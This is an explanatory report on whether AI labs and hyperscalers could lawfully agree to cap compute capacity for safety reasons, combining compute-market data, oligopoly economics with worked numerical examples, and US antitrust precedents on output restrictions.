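# Industry agreements to limit AI capacity and the cartel problem

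## What is an agreement to limit AI capacity, and why would anyone want one?

An agreement to limit AI capacity, or capacity agreement, is an arrangement in which rival companies hold their computing power, or its growth, below the level each would choose alone. Supporters want it for safety. AI models have improved largely because developers train and run them on ever more hardware, so less hardware should mean slower improvement and more time to learn how to control the models. But a promise among competitors to build or produce less is an output restriction, and competitors who restrict output together form a cartel, which competition law is chiefly meant to prevent. Whether AI companies could still lawfully make such a promise depends a good deal on what they would limit and who would have to sign.

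### Compute and the firms that hold it

The AI industry calls computing power "compute." It comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games and which perform many calculations at once. Developers use them for training, which produces a model from data, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users. Capacity is the amount of compute a firm has built or has access to, whether or not the machines are busy.

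That capacity depends on a long supply chain. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for competition officials from mostly rich countries, traces the chain from chip designers and manufacturers to data center operators, who add power, cooling and networking, and then to cloud providers, who sell access to the companies that make AI models. Few firms operate at each stage. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. There are also few hyperscalers, the companies that own very large data centers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

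The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each lab's compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would provide the same computing power. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These figures are rough. The range for DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its lab, its cloud customers and its other operations.

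Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that those five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest selects posts and advertisements for social media feeds or runs models from smaller developers. A limit that only the labs signed would therefore have left most AI compute unrestricted at that date. If the hyperscalers signed, the limit would cover much more, but it would also restrict a great deal of computing unrelated to frontier models. The labs' share is rising, though. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, two leading labs start with 20% of the world's compute, expand a third faster than the total, and hold about 80% within five years.

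### The scale of the buildout

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their own forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts that at nearly three times the level of two years before. Not all of the money buys AI chips, since Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the quarter. But AI is driving the increase, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027. Spending by the AI labs themselves has grown even faster. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023,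 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that this is slower than the roughly sixfold growth of 2023. The total stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year measured.

With growth like that, an agreement can limit capacity without stopping anyone from building. Suppose the world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold over the past year to reach 100 units, which means firms added about 62. Another year at the same rate would take the stock to 260. If the firms instead agreed to repeat last year's additions, and retired nothing, it would reach 162. Capacity would still have risen by more than half, but what matters to a competition authority is that it would be 38% lower than it would have been under competition.

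Much of the coming capacity is also already under contract. Google reported future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September 2026, along with $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. An agreement signed now would have to specify what happens to such orders, and chip suppliers and builders would have their own claims.

### Why no firm slows down alone

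The companies have a commercial reason to keep going because customers are waiting. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, conceded that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in."

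The safety side of the problem is similar, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table shows a version with two labs. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A higher number means an outcome the lab prefers, considering both its commercial position and the danger from a fast race.

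| | Lab B holds back | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A builds | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case, and B does the same for the same reason, so they get 2 each. A binding agreement to hold back would get them 3 each.

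This is the simplest argument for a capacity agreement, and it applies uncomfortably well to other industries. If the numbers in the table represent only profits, they could also describe cement or steel producers who would all earn more if they all produced less. If anything sets the AI case apart, it is the claim that the race endangers people outside the industry, whereas competition between ordinary producers benefits their customers.

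The table may also understate labs' willingness to cooperate, because it ranks being the only lab building above having everyone hold back. A lab that took the danger of its own models seriously enough might prefer that everyone hold back, and it would then do so gladly if it could be sure the others would too. Anthropic has described its position in roughly these terms, saying in a 2026 essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Labs with this view need assurance that the others will hold back, which is easier to provide than a way to remove the temptation to keep building. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of Anthropic's rivals think this way, and a company has every reason to say that it does.

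One firm's restraint achieves little in either case. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026), a specialist in antitrust and AI policy, quotes Anthropic's judgment that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that it thinks is missing. Felstead adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the responsible course is to stay ahead of them. Limiting one firm's capacity also achieves little because, while demand exceeds supply, the chips it declines will probably go to the next buyer in line. Something close to this happened in 2026, when xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented its whole Colossus 1 data center, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of a second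 one.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow. Another possibility is that the labs disagreed with the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a slowdown, but he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that one "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. The failure of the 2023 pause is therefore weaker evidence about coordination than it first appears, since some of the firms saw no reason to stop.

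### Four things rivals could limit

An agreement to "slow down AI" could limit any of several quantities, and the choice affects what the agreement would restrain and how easily a firm could get around it.

The most direct limit is on the chips that each firm acquires. It would have to count computing power rather than units, since newer chips are more powerful. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. Even a count of computing power can mislead. The 2.6-fold growth in the world's compute is measured for one standard type of arithmetic. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold over the same period. The limit would also have to cover rented chips, or it would barely affect OpenAI and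 Anthropic.

Rivals might instead limit the electrical power of their data centers, which outsiders can check at least roughly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates capacity from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of the estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The largest site on the list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together add significant capacity. A power limit also allows more computing over time, because chips become more efficient. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, OpenAI's power capacity rose about 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while its computing power rose about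 17-fold, an increase of nearly 80% in computing power per watt.

A third candidate is the size of training runs, which researchers measure by the total number of calculations that go into a model. Epoch AI finds that this figure has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, and estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5×10²⁶ operations. A limit on training runs would restrict one use of the firms' capacity but not the capacity itself. A company could honor the limit and still build data centers, using them to serve customers' requests or run smaller experiments. Such experiments, rather than final training runs, took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Outsiders also know little about the size of closed models' training runs since early 2025, so a breach would be hard to spot.

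Last, the firms could limit how quickly their models improve or when they release them. This is what "pacing" has come to mean in 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified level of capability. The definition doesn't mention hardware, so a firm could double its data centers and still keep to the agreed pace.

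Only the limits on chips and on power limit capacity itself. Their advantage over the other limits is that a data center takes years to plan and build and is very hard to hide, while a training run is just software running inside one. But OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its users in 2025, so a cap on the total would affect ordinary customers as well as new models, and would tend to make compute more expensive for everyone who buys it. A cap also wouldn't stop progress, because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

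As of early December 2026, no frontier lab or hyperscaler appears to have publicly proposed a joint limit on capacity. The closest statements are about the pace of capabilities. Amodei asks companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" but says that pacing does not mean halting model training. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), by five state legislators, goes further in urging the labs to act together. It calls for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties can verify, but it does not mention compute either. Meanwhile, Amazon and Google have told investors to expect still higher capital spending in 2027. The case for examining a capacity agreement is that compute is the part of AI development that outsiders can most easily count.

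The companies might nevertheless have financial reasons to welcome an agreement. The four big spenders' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day after reporting its results. Shareholders might be pleased to see all the companies build less at once. The safety argument could still be sincere, but a regulator would have trouble telling the safety motive from the financial one.

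### What competition law is for

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, protects rivalry between firms, on the theory that rivalry gives buyers lower prices, more output and better products than firms would offer if they could agree on these things among themselves. In the United States, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce it. State attorneys general and injured customers can also sue independently, and the customers may recover three times their losses. In the European Union, the European Commission and national authorities enforce it. A firm that decides alone to build fewer data centers ordinarily has little to fear from competition law, because its rivals can still expand and serve the customers it turns away. An agreement removes that safeguard because the rivals have promised not to expand. This creates a problem that Felstead describes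 for a pause and that applies equally to a cap on capacity. A lab that holds back by itself runs little legal risk but also changes little. To change more, it needs commitments from its rivals, a way to check them and some penalty for cheating, and these would prove to a court that an agreement exists.

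## How does limiting capacity raise prices, and when could it still do good?

Rival firms can raise prices without discussing them if they agree to build less. With less to sell, they can charge more for each unit, and some buyers who would have paid the old price go without. Economists usually explain this with a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Each firm chooses its output without knowing its rivals' choices, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer. Each firm holds back a little because extra output lowers the price of everything it sells, but it has no reason to consider that this also lowers its rivals' earnings. When the firms decide together, they count that loss too and hold back much more.

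### An example with four firms

Suppose four identical firms rent out compute. The price is 100 minus their total capacity, and each unit costs 20 to provide. If three firms have built 16 units each, or 48 in all, and the fourth builds q, the price is 52 − q and the fourth firm's profit is q × (32 − q). This profit is highest when q is 16. The same calculation applies to every firm, so when all four have 16 units, no firm gains by building more or less on its own. Total capacity is 64, the price is 36, and each firm earns 16 × 16 = 256.

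If the firms instead agree on a total, Q, their combined profit is Q × (80 − Q), which is highest when Q is 40. Each firm builds 10, the price rises to 60, and each earns 400.

Buyers lose more than the firms gain. Economists measure what buyers gain from a market as the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Here that difference falls from 2,048 to 800, a loss of 1,248. The firms together gain 576, so the combined loss is 672. This loss comes from the 24 units the firms no longer build, which buyers valued at an average of 28 more than they cost (24 × 28 = 672).

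### When firms set prices rather than quantities

AI companies post prices and undercut each other, rather than handing their capacity to an auctioneer who finds the right price. Joseph Bertrand assumed this kind of competition when he criticized Cournot's model in 1883. If two firms sell the same thing at the same cost, and each can serve every customer, either can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls to cost, which is 20 in the example.

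Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that price competition produces Cournot's result if firms have to build capacity first. In their model, two firms choose their capacities at the same time, see what the other has built, and then set prices independently. Customers go to the cheaper firm until it is full. Under mild assumptions about demand, the only equilibrium outcome is that the firms build the Cournot quantities and charge the Cournot price.

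Each of the four firms above has 16 units, charges 36 and sells everything it has. A firm that cuts its price to 35 has no more units to sell, so it earns 1 less on each. A firm that raises its price to 40 sells only 12 units, and its revenue drops from 576 to 480. If the firms have agreed to build only 10 units each, the same incentives keep the price at 60. A firm gains nothing by cutting its price, and raising it to 65 reduces its revenue from 600 to 325. The firms can set prices without any contact and the price will still be 60, so a limit on capacity has the same effect as an agreement on price.

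The order of decisions suits AI fairly well, since a data center takes years to build and a company can change its prices overnight. But Kreps and Scheinkman's result assumes that products are interchangeable and that extra capacity costs something, though it need not cost much compared with running it. They call their rule for deciding which customers get the cheaper units "not innocuous," and they say that real markets have more than one stage and probably more than two. *On the Relationship Between Quantity Precommitment and Cournot Games* extends the result, under certain conditions, to firms whose products differ, as AI models do. Unpredictable demand is more of a problem. Colleagues suggested to Kreps and Scheinkman that it would change the outcome dramatically, and they left the question open. AI companies that overestimate demand can end up with idle machines, which gives them a reason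 to cut prices.

### Compute prices in 2025 and 2026

The compute shortage of 2026 gives some idea of what happens to prices when demand exceeds supply, although no agreement caused it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most observers had expected it to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. Growing demand was the main cause, but supply also played a part. Memory chips had become several times more expensive, and server makers had raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen. Some operators responded by delaying or abandoning new data centers, which made the shortage worse. They acted separately, but the effect on renters was much like that of a joint limit.

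SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a lot before buyers cut back. A capacity limit would then be more profitable than in the example, because a given cut in capacity would raise the price more.

Providers elsewhere also raised prices. Tencent's cloud division in China announced a 5% increase for AI compute from May, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2026). Nebius, which rents out GPUs, raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October, as Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. Customers in a hurry paid the most. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, found that contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million a year per megawatt of data center capacity, while five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Part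 of that gap compensates the owner for the risk that a short-term customer will leave, so the full gap overstates the effect of scarcity.

AI companies charge users by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, and token prices fell sharply in 2026 while chip rents rose. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Between October and November the average price fell 39% and paid use rose 79%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). That average is weighted by use, so it also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

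This limits what the example can predict, though it doesn't refute the Cournot result. The "price" in the example is closest to the rent for chips. Token prices also depend on how many tokens a chip can produce, which has been rising quickly, and on whether a lab will temporarily lose money to win customers. A capacity limit could therefore raise chip rents well before users noticed. Token prices might never rise, but instead fall less than they otherwise would have.

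By late November rents were falling too. The Information reported a sudden surplus of supply in *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, and in early December it published *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by almost 30% as Anthropic returned chips it had rented. Rents have been falling for only a few weeks, and the decline may not last. If it does, an agreement to build less would protect the companies from falling prices as well as slow the race.

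### When a limit does more good than harm

The example has so far counted only buyers and firms. Suppose each unit of capacity also does harm worth h to people outside the market, for instance by adding to the risk that someone loses control of a dangerous model. Economists call this a negative externality. The firms' agreement removes 24 units, so it spares outsiders harm worth 24 × h, but it costs buyers and firms 672. The agreement is better overall than competition when h is more than 28 (672 ÷ 24).

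A limit that does better than competition may not be the best one. Capacity is at the right level when the last unit is worth exactly what it costs everyone, including outsiders. A buyer values the last unit at 100 − Q and its full cost is 20 + h, so the best total is 80 − h. The firms' limit of 40 is exactly right if h is 40. The table gives the net benefit to buyers, firms and outsiders together.

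| Harm per unit (h) | Best total capacity | Net benefit under competition (64 units) | Net benefit under the firms' limit (40 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 3,072 | 2,400 |
| 16 | 64 | 2,048 | 1,760 |
| 28 | 52 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| 40 | 40 | 512 | 800 |
| 60 | 20 | −768 | 0 |

When h is 16, four competing firms happen to build the right amount, because large firms with few rivals already hold back somewhat. More generally, according to the textbook chapter *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities*, a fully competitive market always produces too much external harm, while a market with few firms may produce too much or too little. If h is between 16 and 28, some restraint would help, but the firms' limit is so strict that having no limit would be better. If h is above 40, their limit is too loose.

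The members of OPEC, a group of oil-exporting states, limit their output to support the price of oil, which also helps the climate because less oil is burned. In *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2024) estimate that OPEC's market power kept more than 67 billion tons of carbon dioxide out of the air between 1970 and 2021. They value the avoided damage at $4,073 billion, more than the loss from distorting which producers supplied the world's oil. They credit the economist James Buchanan's 1969 work for the idea that market power can offset an external harm.

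The oil result depends on the price put on the harm. The figures from Asker and colleagues work out at roughly $61 of damage per ton, and a much lower value could reverse the conclusion. Researchers have spent decades estimating the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but there is no agreed figure for a unit of compute, and opinions vary enormously. People who think the dangers of AI are mostly imaginary would put h near zero, which makes the agreement simply a cartel. If h is 80 or more, the best amount of capacity in the example is zero.

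The same agreement can therefore be a cartel and a safety measure at once, and the firms' profits don't reveal whether it does more good than harm. Each firm earns 256 under competition. It earns 364 if the joint total is 52, 400 if it is 40 and 300 if it is 20. These are the best totals when h is 28, 40 and 60, so a well-chosen limit would raise profits in all three cases, and so would a badly chosen one. A regulator who objects to any safety agreement that makes its members richer would reject good limits as well as bad ones. (An American court would probably not weigh the safety benefit in any case.)

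The firms also have no reason to stop at the right level. Their combined profit peaks at 40 whatever h is, because the harm falls on other people. They would want a tighter limit than safety required if the right total were 52, and a looser one if it were 20. The people running the companies may care about safety and accept lower profits for its sake, but nothing in the agreement itself gives them a reason to choose the right total. Each firm would also profit from secretly building more than its share.

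### A tax or a public cap

A government could produce the same cut in capacity without letting the firms keep the gain. In the example, a tax of 30 on each unit of capacity raises the firms' cost from 20 to 50. If they compete as before, each builds 10 and the price is 60. The government could instead cap the total at 40 and require a permit for each unit. Each permit would be worth 40 to a firm, the price of 60 minus the cost of 20, so a competitive auction would raise 1,600.

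| | Total capacity | Price | Buyers' gain | Firms' profit | Public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 64 | 36 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 0 |
| Firms' joint limit | 40 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Tax of 30 per unit | 40 | 60 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Public cap, permits auctioned | 40 | 60 | 800 | 0 | 1,600 |

Buyers lose 1,248 however the cut comes about, but a tax or an auction gives the government money to compensate them. How the government hands out permits matters as much as the cap itself. If it gave each firm 10 free permits, the firms would earn exactly what they would have earned as a cartel, without the legal risk. Established firms might lobby for free permits in proportion to their existing capacity.

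A tax should equal the harm only in a fully competitive market. The four firms here already hold back capacity, so when h is 40, a tax of 40 would lead them to build only 32 units instead of the right amount, 40. If they had also formed a cartel, the same tax would lead them to build only 20.

A tax or public cap shares one weakness with a private agreement, since someone still has to estimate h. But a government can choose the level to protect the people at risk and revise it as evidence comes in, while the firms would set a limit that also determines their profits. A government can also bind companies that would never have signed a private agreement. However, legislation is slow, and supporters of a private agreement could reasonably reply that an imperfect limit this year would do more good than a better one after the danger has arrived.

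### What the example leaves out

The example holds demand fixed, but demand for compute is growing. Suppose demand grows until the price is 180 minus total capacity. Four competing firms would now build 128 units and charge 52. If an old agreement still held them to 40 units, the price would be 140 and the combined loss to buyers and firms would be 6,688, about ten times the original figure. The limit would beat competition only if the harm per unit exceeded 76, rather than 28. Any real agreement would therefore need a schedule for raising the limit, and the market is changing quickly enough for that schedule to matter a great deal. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the industry will add about 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. At least one prominent investor thinks half of that is more realistic, and the right limit would differ a lot between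 the two forecasts.

The example also assumes that firms sell all their compute, but they use much of it for research, so less capacity today means weaker models later. That would be a further loss to customers on top of the 672, possibly a larger one, though slower progress is exactly what supporters of a limit want. But the labs decide how to divide their compute. If they believed that their future depended on research, they might protect it and turn customers away. Prices would then rise at once, and progress would slow much less than the cut in capacity suggests. Safety research needs compute too, and the labs might not put it first when dividing what remains.

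Finally, h is the same for every unit in the example, but the danger from real compute depends on how people use it. A chip that ranks videos for a social media feed poses little of the risk that worries supporters of a limit. One that helps train a model to find weaknesses in software might pose a lot. The economist Charles Plott described this problem using a factory whose smoke harms the business next door. Earlier writers had proposed taxing the factory's product. In *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, Plott called this "fundamentally incorrect" except under rather restrictive conditions, because the harm comes from the smoke. A limit on total capacity has the same defect, since it reduces harmless uses along with dangerous ones and leaves the companies to decide which to give up. Limits on large training runs or on the release of new models would target the danger more directly, though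 they are harder to check.

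## Would an American court condemn the agreement without weighing safety?

In the example with four firms, a joint limit does more good than harm once each unit of capacity does enough damage to outsiders. An American judge would probably never estimate that damage, because courts ordinarily condemn an agreement among rivals to restrict output whatever the reasons for it. Under the more forgiving test for other agreements, the only benefits courts consider are benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe isn't one of them. The companies would have to convince a court that AI is an exception, or design the limit so that it doesn't depend on promises between rivals.

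### Section 1 and its tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." Taken literally, this would outlaw most business contracts, since a factory that promises its output to one buyer can no longer sell it to another. Courts therefore read the statute as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable.

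Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or restrict output normally fall under this rule. Once a plaintiff proves that firms made such an agreement, the firms can't defend it by showing that their prices were fair or their motives were good.

The rule of reason covers most other agreements. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, usually by defining a market and pointing to higher prices or lower output in it. The firms can then point to a benefit to competition, such as a product none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. If that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit. Judges sometimes shorten this inquiry to a "quick look" when anyone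 with a basic knowledge of economics could see the harm.

A third doctrine deals with restraints that form part of a larger deal. In 1711 an English court enforced a bakery seller's promise not to compete with the buyer in the same area for a limited time. Few people would pay much for a bakery if the seller could open another one next door. American judges distinguish such "ancillary" restraints from "naked" ones, which have no legitimate venture behind them. They apply the rule of reason to an ancillary restraint if it is subordinate to the venture and reasonably necessary for the venture to work.

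A capacity agreement on its own is naked, because the labs agree to nothing except the limit. Suppose two labs also built a joint facility to test their models for dangerous abilities. A rule that neither could use the other's confidential results to improve its own products would probably be ancillary, since neither would share results without it. A promise to build fewer data centers would be much harder to defend, because the facility could operate without it. The labs might argue that testing is pointless if development moves faster than the tests. A court would then ask why they had not agreed only to hold back the models being tested.

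A court would consider the signatories' market power under the rule of reason, but not under the per se rule. The five leading labs could argue that they probably used less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025, so other firms would be able to expand and serve their customers. A plaintiff would reply that the relevant market is frontier models, where the same five firms face few serious rivals. The hyperscalers would have more trouble than the labs under either market definition.

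### What the companies would risk

The penalties for violating Section 1 have grown greatly since 1940, when a violation was a misdemeanor punishable by up to a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. By 1990 it was a felony, and a company could be fined up to $1 million. In 2004 Congress raised the limits to $100 million for a company and to $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. A court can impose a higher fine if the gain or loss from the violation was large enough. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it generally reserves them for agreements that are illegal per se. It would also have to prove criminal intent. Companies that announced a safety agreement openly would be unusual defendants, but few executives would want to rely on that.

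Civil damages are the more likely danger. In the example, the firms' joint limit raises the price from 36 to 60, and customers buy 40 units, so they overpay by 24 × 40 = 960. A court would triple this to 2,880, which exceeds the firms' combined profit of 1,600 under the agreement. The agreement added only 576 to that profit. Plaintiffs can also collect the whole amount from any one firm, which then has no right under federal law to make the others contribute. A small lab that signed a limit alongside Microsoft and Amazon could in principle owe damages on their sales as well as its own.

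A friendly administration could not remove this risk, because states and customers could still sue, the states under their own laws as well as federal law and the customers in class actions. Felstead thinks a lab's general counsel would therefore have to expect years of litigation, even if the lab had a reasonable chance of winning. Felstead (2025) adds in a longer analysis, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that antitrust investigations take so much time and money that agencies don't open one merely because competitors are working together. This is somewhat reassuring for labs that test each other's models, but less so for companies that have agreed to limit what they build.

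### Taking supply off the market

The closest older case to a capacity limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co* (1940), which involved surplus gasoline. The glut worsened when drillers found the huge East Texas oil field in 1930, and at one point crude oil sold for 10 to 15 cents a barrel. Small refiners had little storage and had to sell their gasoline at whatever price they could get. In 1935 and 1936 the major oil companies organized a program to buy it up. They regularly worked out the size of the surplus, assigned each small refiner to a large buyer, and bought at the going market price.

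These sales made up less than 5% of the gasoline sold in ten Midwestern states. But the major companies' contracts with wholesalers tied the price to this small market, so propping up prices there raised them across the region. The companies also had a public-interest argument, because low prices were forcing owners to abandon low-yielding wells that held about 40% of the country's known oil reserves, and abandoned wells were difficult or impossible to reopen.

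A jury convicted the companies, and the Court upheld the convictions. It held that a combination formed to raise or stabilize prices, and having that effect, is illegal per se, whatever method its members use. They don't need to control the market, and the Court added in a footnote that they don't need to succeed. It also refused to consider whether the surplus had been doing harm, since that would make the reasonableness of prices an issue in every case. A price that was reasonable when set could later become unreasonable, with nobody supervising it. A fixed limit on capacity has the same problem. In the example, growing demand made an old limit about ten times as costly.

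The defendants also said that federal officials had known about the program. Officials had approved similar buying programs in 1934, under a New Deal statute that let industries seek exemption from the Sherman Act. But the companies never obtained approval for this one, and the Court held that government employees who "winked at" it could not give the companies immunity. Any approval would also have lapsed with the statute in June 1935. AI companies that relied on private encouragement from the White House or a regulator would be just as exposed to antitrust liability.

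The oil companies set out to raise prices, whereas AI companies would describe higher prices as an unwanted side effect. The AI companies could also cite *Appalachian Coals* (1933), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let coal producers facing a similar glut sell through a joint agency. In the gasoline case, however, the Court explained that the coal producers had neither the intent nor the power to fix market prices. Hyperscalers with 71% of the world's AI compute could hardly claim to lack that power. Their different purpose would not help much either, because courts ordinarily treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself.

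### Safety and other good causes

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society with 69,000 members made the safety argument that AI companies would most like to make. Its code of ethics forbade members to quote a price until the client had chosen an engineer, and required them to withdraw if the client insisted on comparing prices. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers to offer the lowest price and skimp on design, which would endanger the public.

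The trial court never determined whether bidding had made any structure less safe, and the Supreme Court held that it didn't have to. Under the rule of reason, a judge asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, because Congress has already decided that competition is good. The Court called the society's defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It observed that cars, drugs, foods and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute. Under this reasoning, anyone who believes an industry would do better with less competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

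The requirement to justify an agreement by its effect on competition matters more to a capacity agreement than the per se rule does. Even under the rule of reason, a lawyer would have to present safety as a benefit to competition, and evidence that the limit had made a catastrophe less likely would be irrelevant.

The decision leaves some room for safety measures. Each engineer could still refuse to bid until he understood the job. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that courts had upheld sellers' restrictions on how others market a product, if the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and served mainly to protect the public. A single lab could use similar reasoning to justify controlling who gets access to its most dangerous model. An agreement among several labs to build less would go much further than that.

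The U.S. Supreme Court case *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) concerned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C. About 100 private lawyers there regularly represented poor defendants, and the city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In September 1983 about 90% of them stopped taking new cases until the city paid more. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and the city raised the rate to $35. The lawyers said that better pay would benefit the defendants, who were not the ones paying, by giving them better representation. The judge who first heard the case wanted to dismiss it because he saw no harm, but the Federal Trade Commission found that the boycott would cost the city an extra $4 million to $5 million a year.

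The Supreme Court ruled against the lawyers. It called their boycott a naked restraint of price and output and said it was not its job to judge such an agreement's "social utility or political wisdom." It compared the per se rule to laws against speeding and stunt flying, which apply to skilled drivers and pilots as well as reckless ones. The lawyers also claimed they were only petitioning the government, which antitrust law allows competitors to do together. The Court replied that they had used the boycott itself to extract the money. By the same reasoning, AI companies could jointly lobby for a legal cap on compute but could not jointly stop building to force the government to adopt one.

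### Exceptions to the per se rule

An output limit does not always fall under the per se rule. In 1981 the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, adopted a plan that restricted how many football games its members could sell to television. Its stated aim was to protect attendance at live games. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the plan, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Board of Regents of University of Oklahoma* (1984).

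In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits per se "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high." It applied the rule of reason instead because a football league cannot exist unless its members agree on matters such as the rules of play and the size of the field. The NCAA still lost, because its television plan raised prices and reduced the number of televised games, and the Court found no benefit to competition that made up for this. The Court also rejected the argument that the plan protected attendance at live games, because that argument assumed live games could not survive competition from television.

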